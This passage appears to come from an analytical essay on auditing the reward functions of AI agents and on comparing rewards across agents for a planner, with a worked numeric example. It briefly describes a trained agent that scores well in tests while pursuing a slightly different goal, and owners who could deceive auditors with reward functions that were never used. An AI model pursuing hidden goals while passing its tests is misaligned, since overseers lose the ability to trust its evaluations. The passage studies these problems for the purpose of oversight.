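The training records help establish that the reward function in the file is the one used to train the robot. They can show the discount factor, the length of each run and any late changes to the rewards. An auditor could repeat part of the training and check whether it produces a similar policy. Without such a check, an owner could submit a convenient reward function that was never used to train the robot.

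Even a genuine reward function may be a poor guide to what an agent pursues. Training may have produced an agent that earns high rewards in tests but pursues something slightly different. A language model may have learned from several reward models in succession, and its owner's instructions may now matter more than any of them. The auditor would then have to rely on the agent's behaviour, despite the limits described earlier.

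An owner who expects an inspection could also train A from the start on rewards that make S2 nearly worthless. The auditor would find nothing false, but if the planner picked S2 anyway, A would have little incentive to do useful work under it. Multiplying every reward by ten does not weaken A's incentive in this way.

Suppose the inspection confirms rewards of 10, 6, 1 and 0 for A and 1, 6, 9 and 0 for B. This shows that S2 lies 60% of the way from S4 to A's favourite on A's scale, and two thirds of the way from S4 to B's favourite on B's scale. It doesn't show whether A's gain of 4 from moving from S2 to S1 matters more than B's loss of 5. If the code had contained 100, 60, 10 and 0 for A, the inspection would also have confirmed those numbers. To compare the gain with the loss, the planner needs evidence from outside both reward functions.
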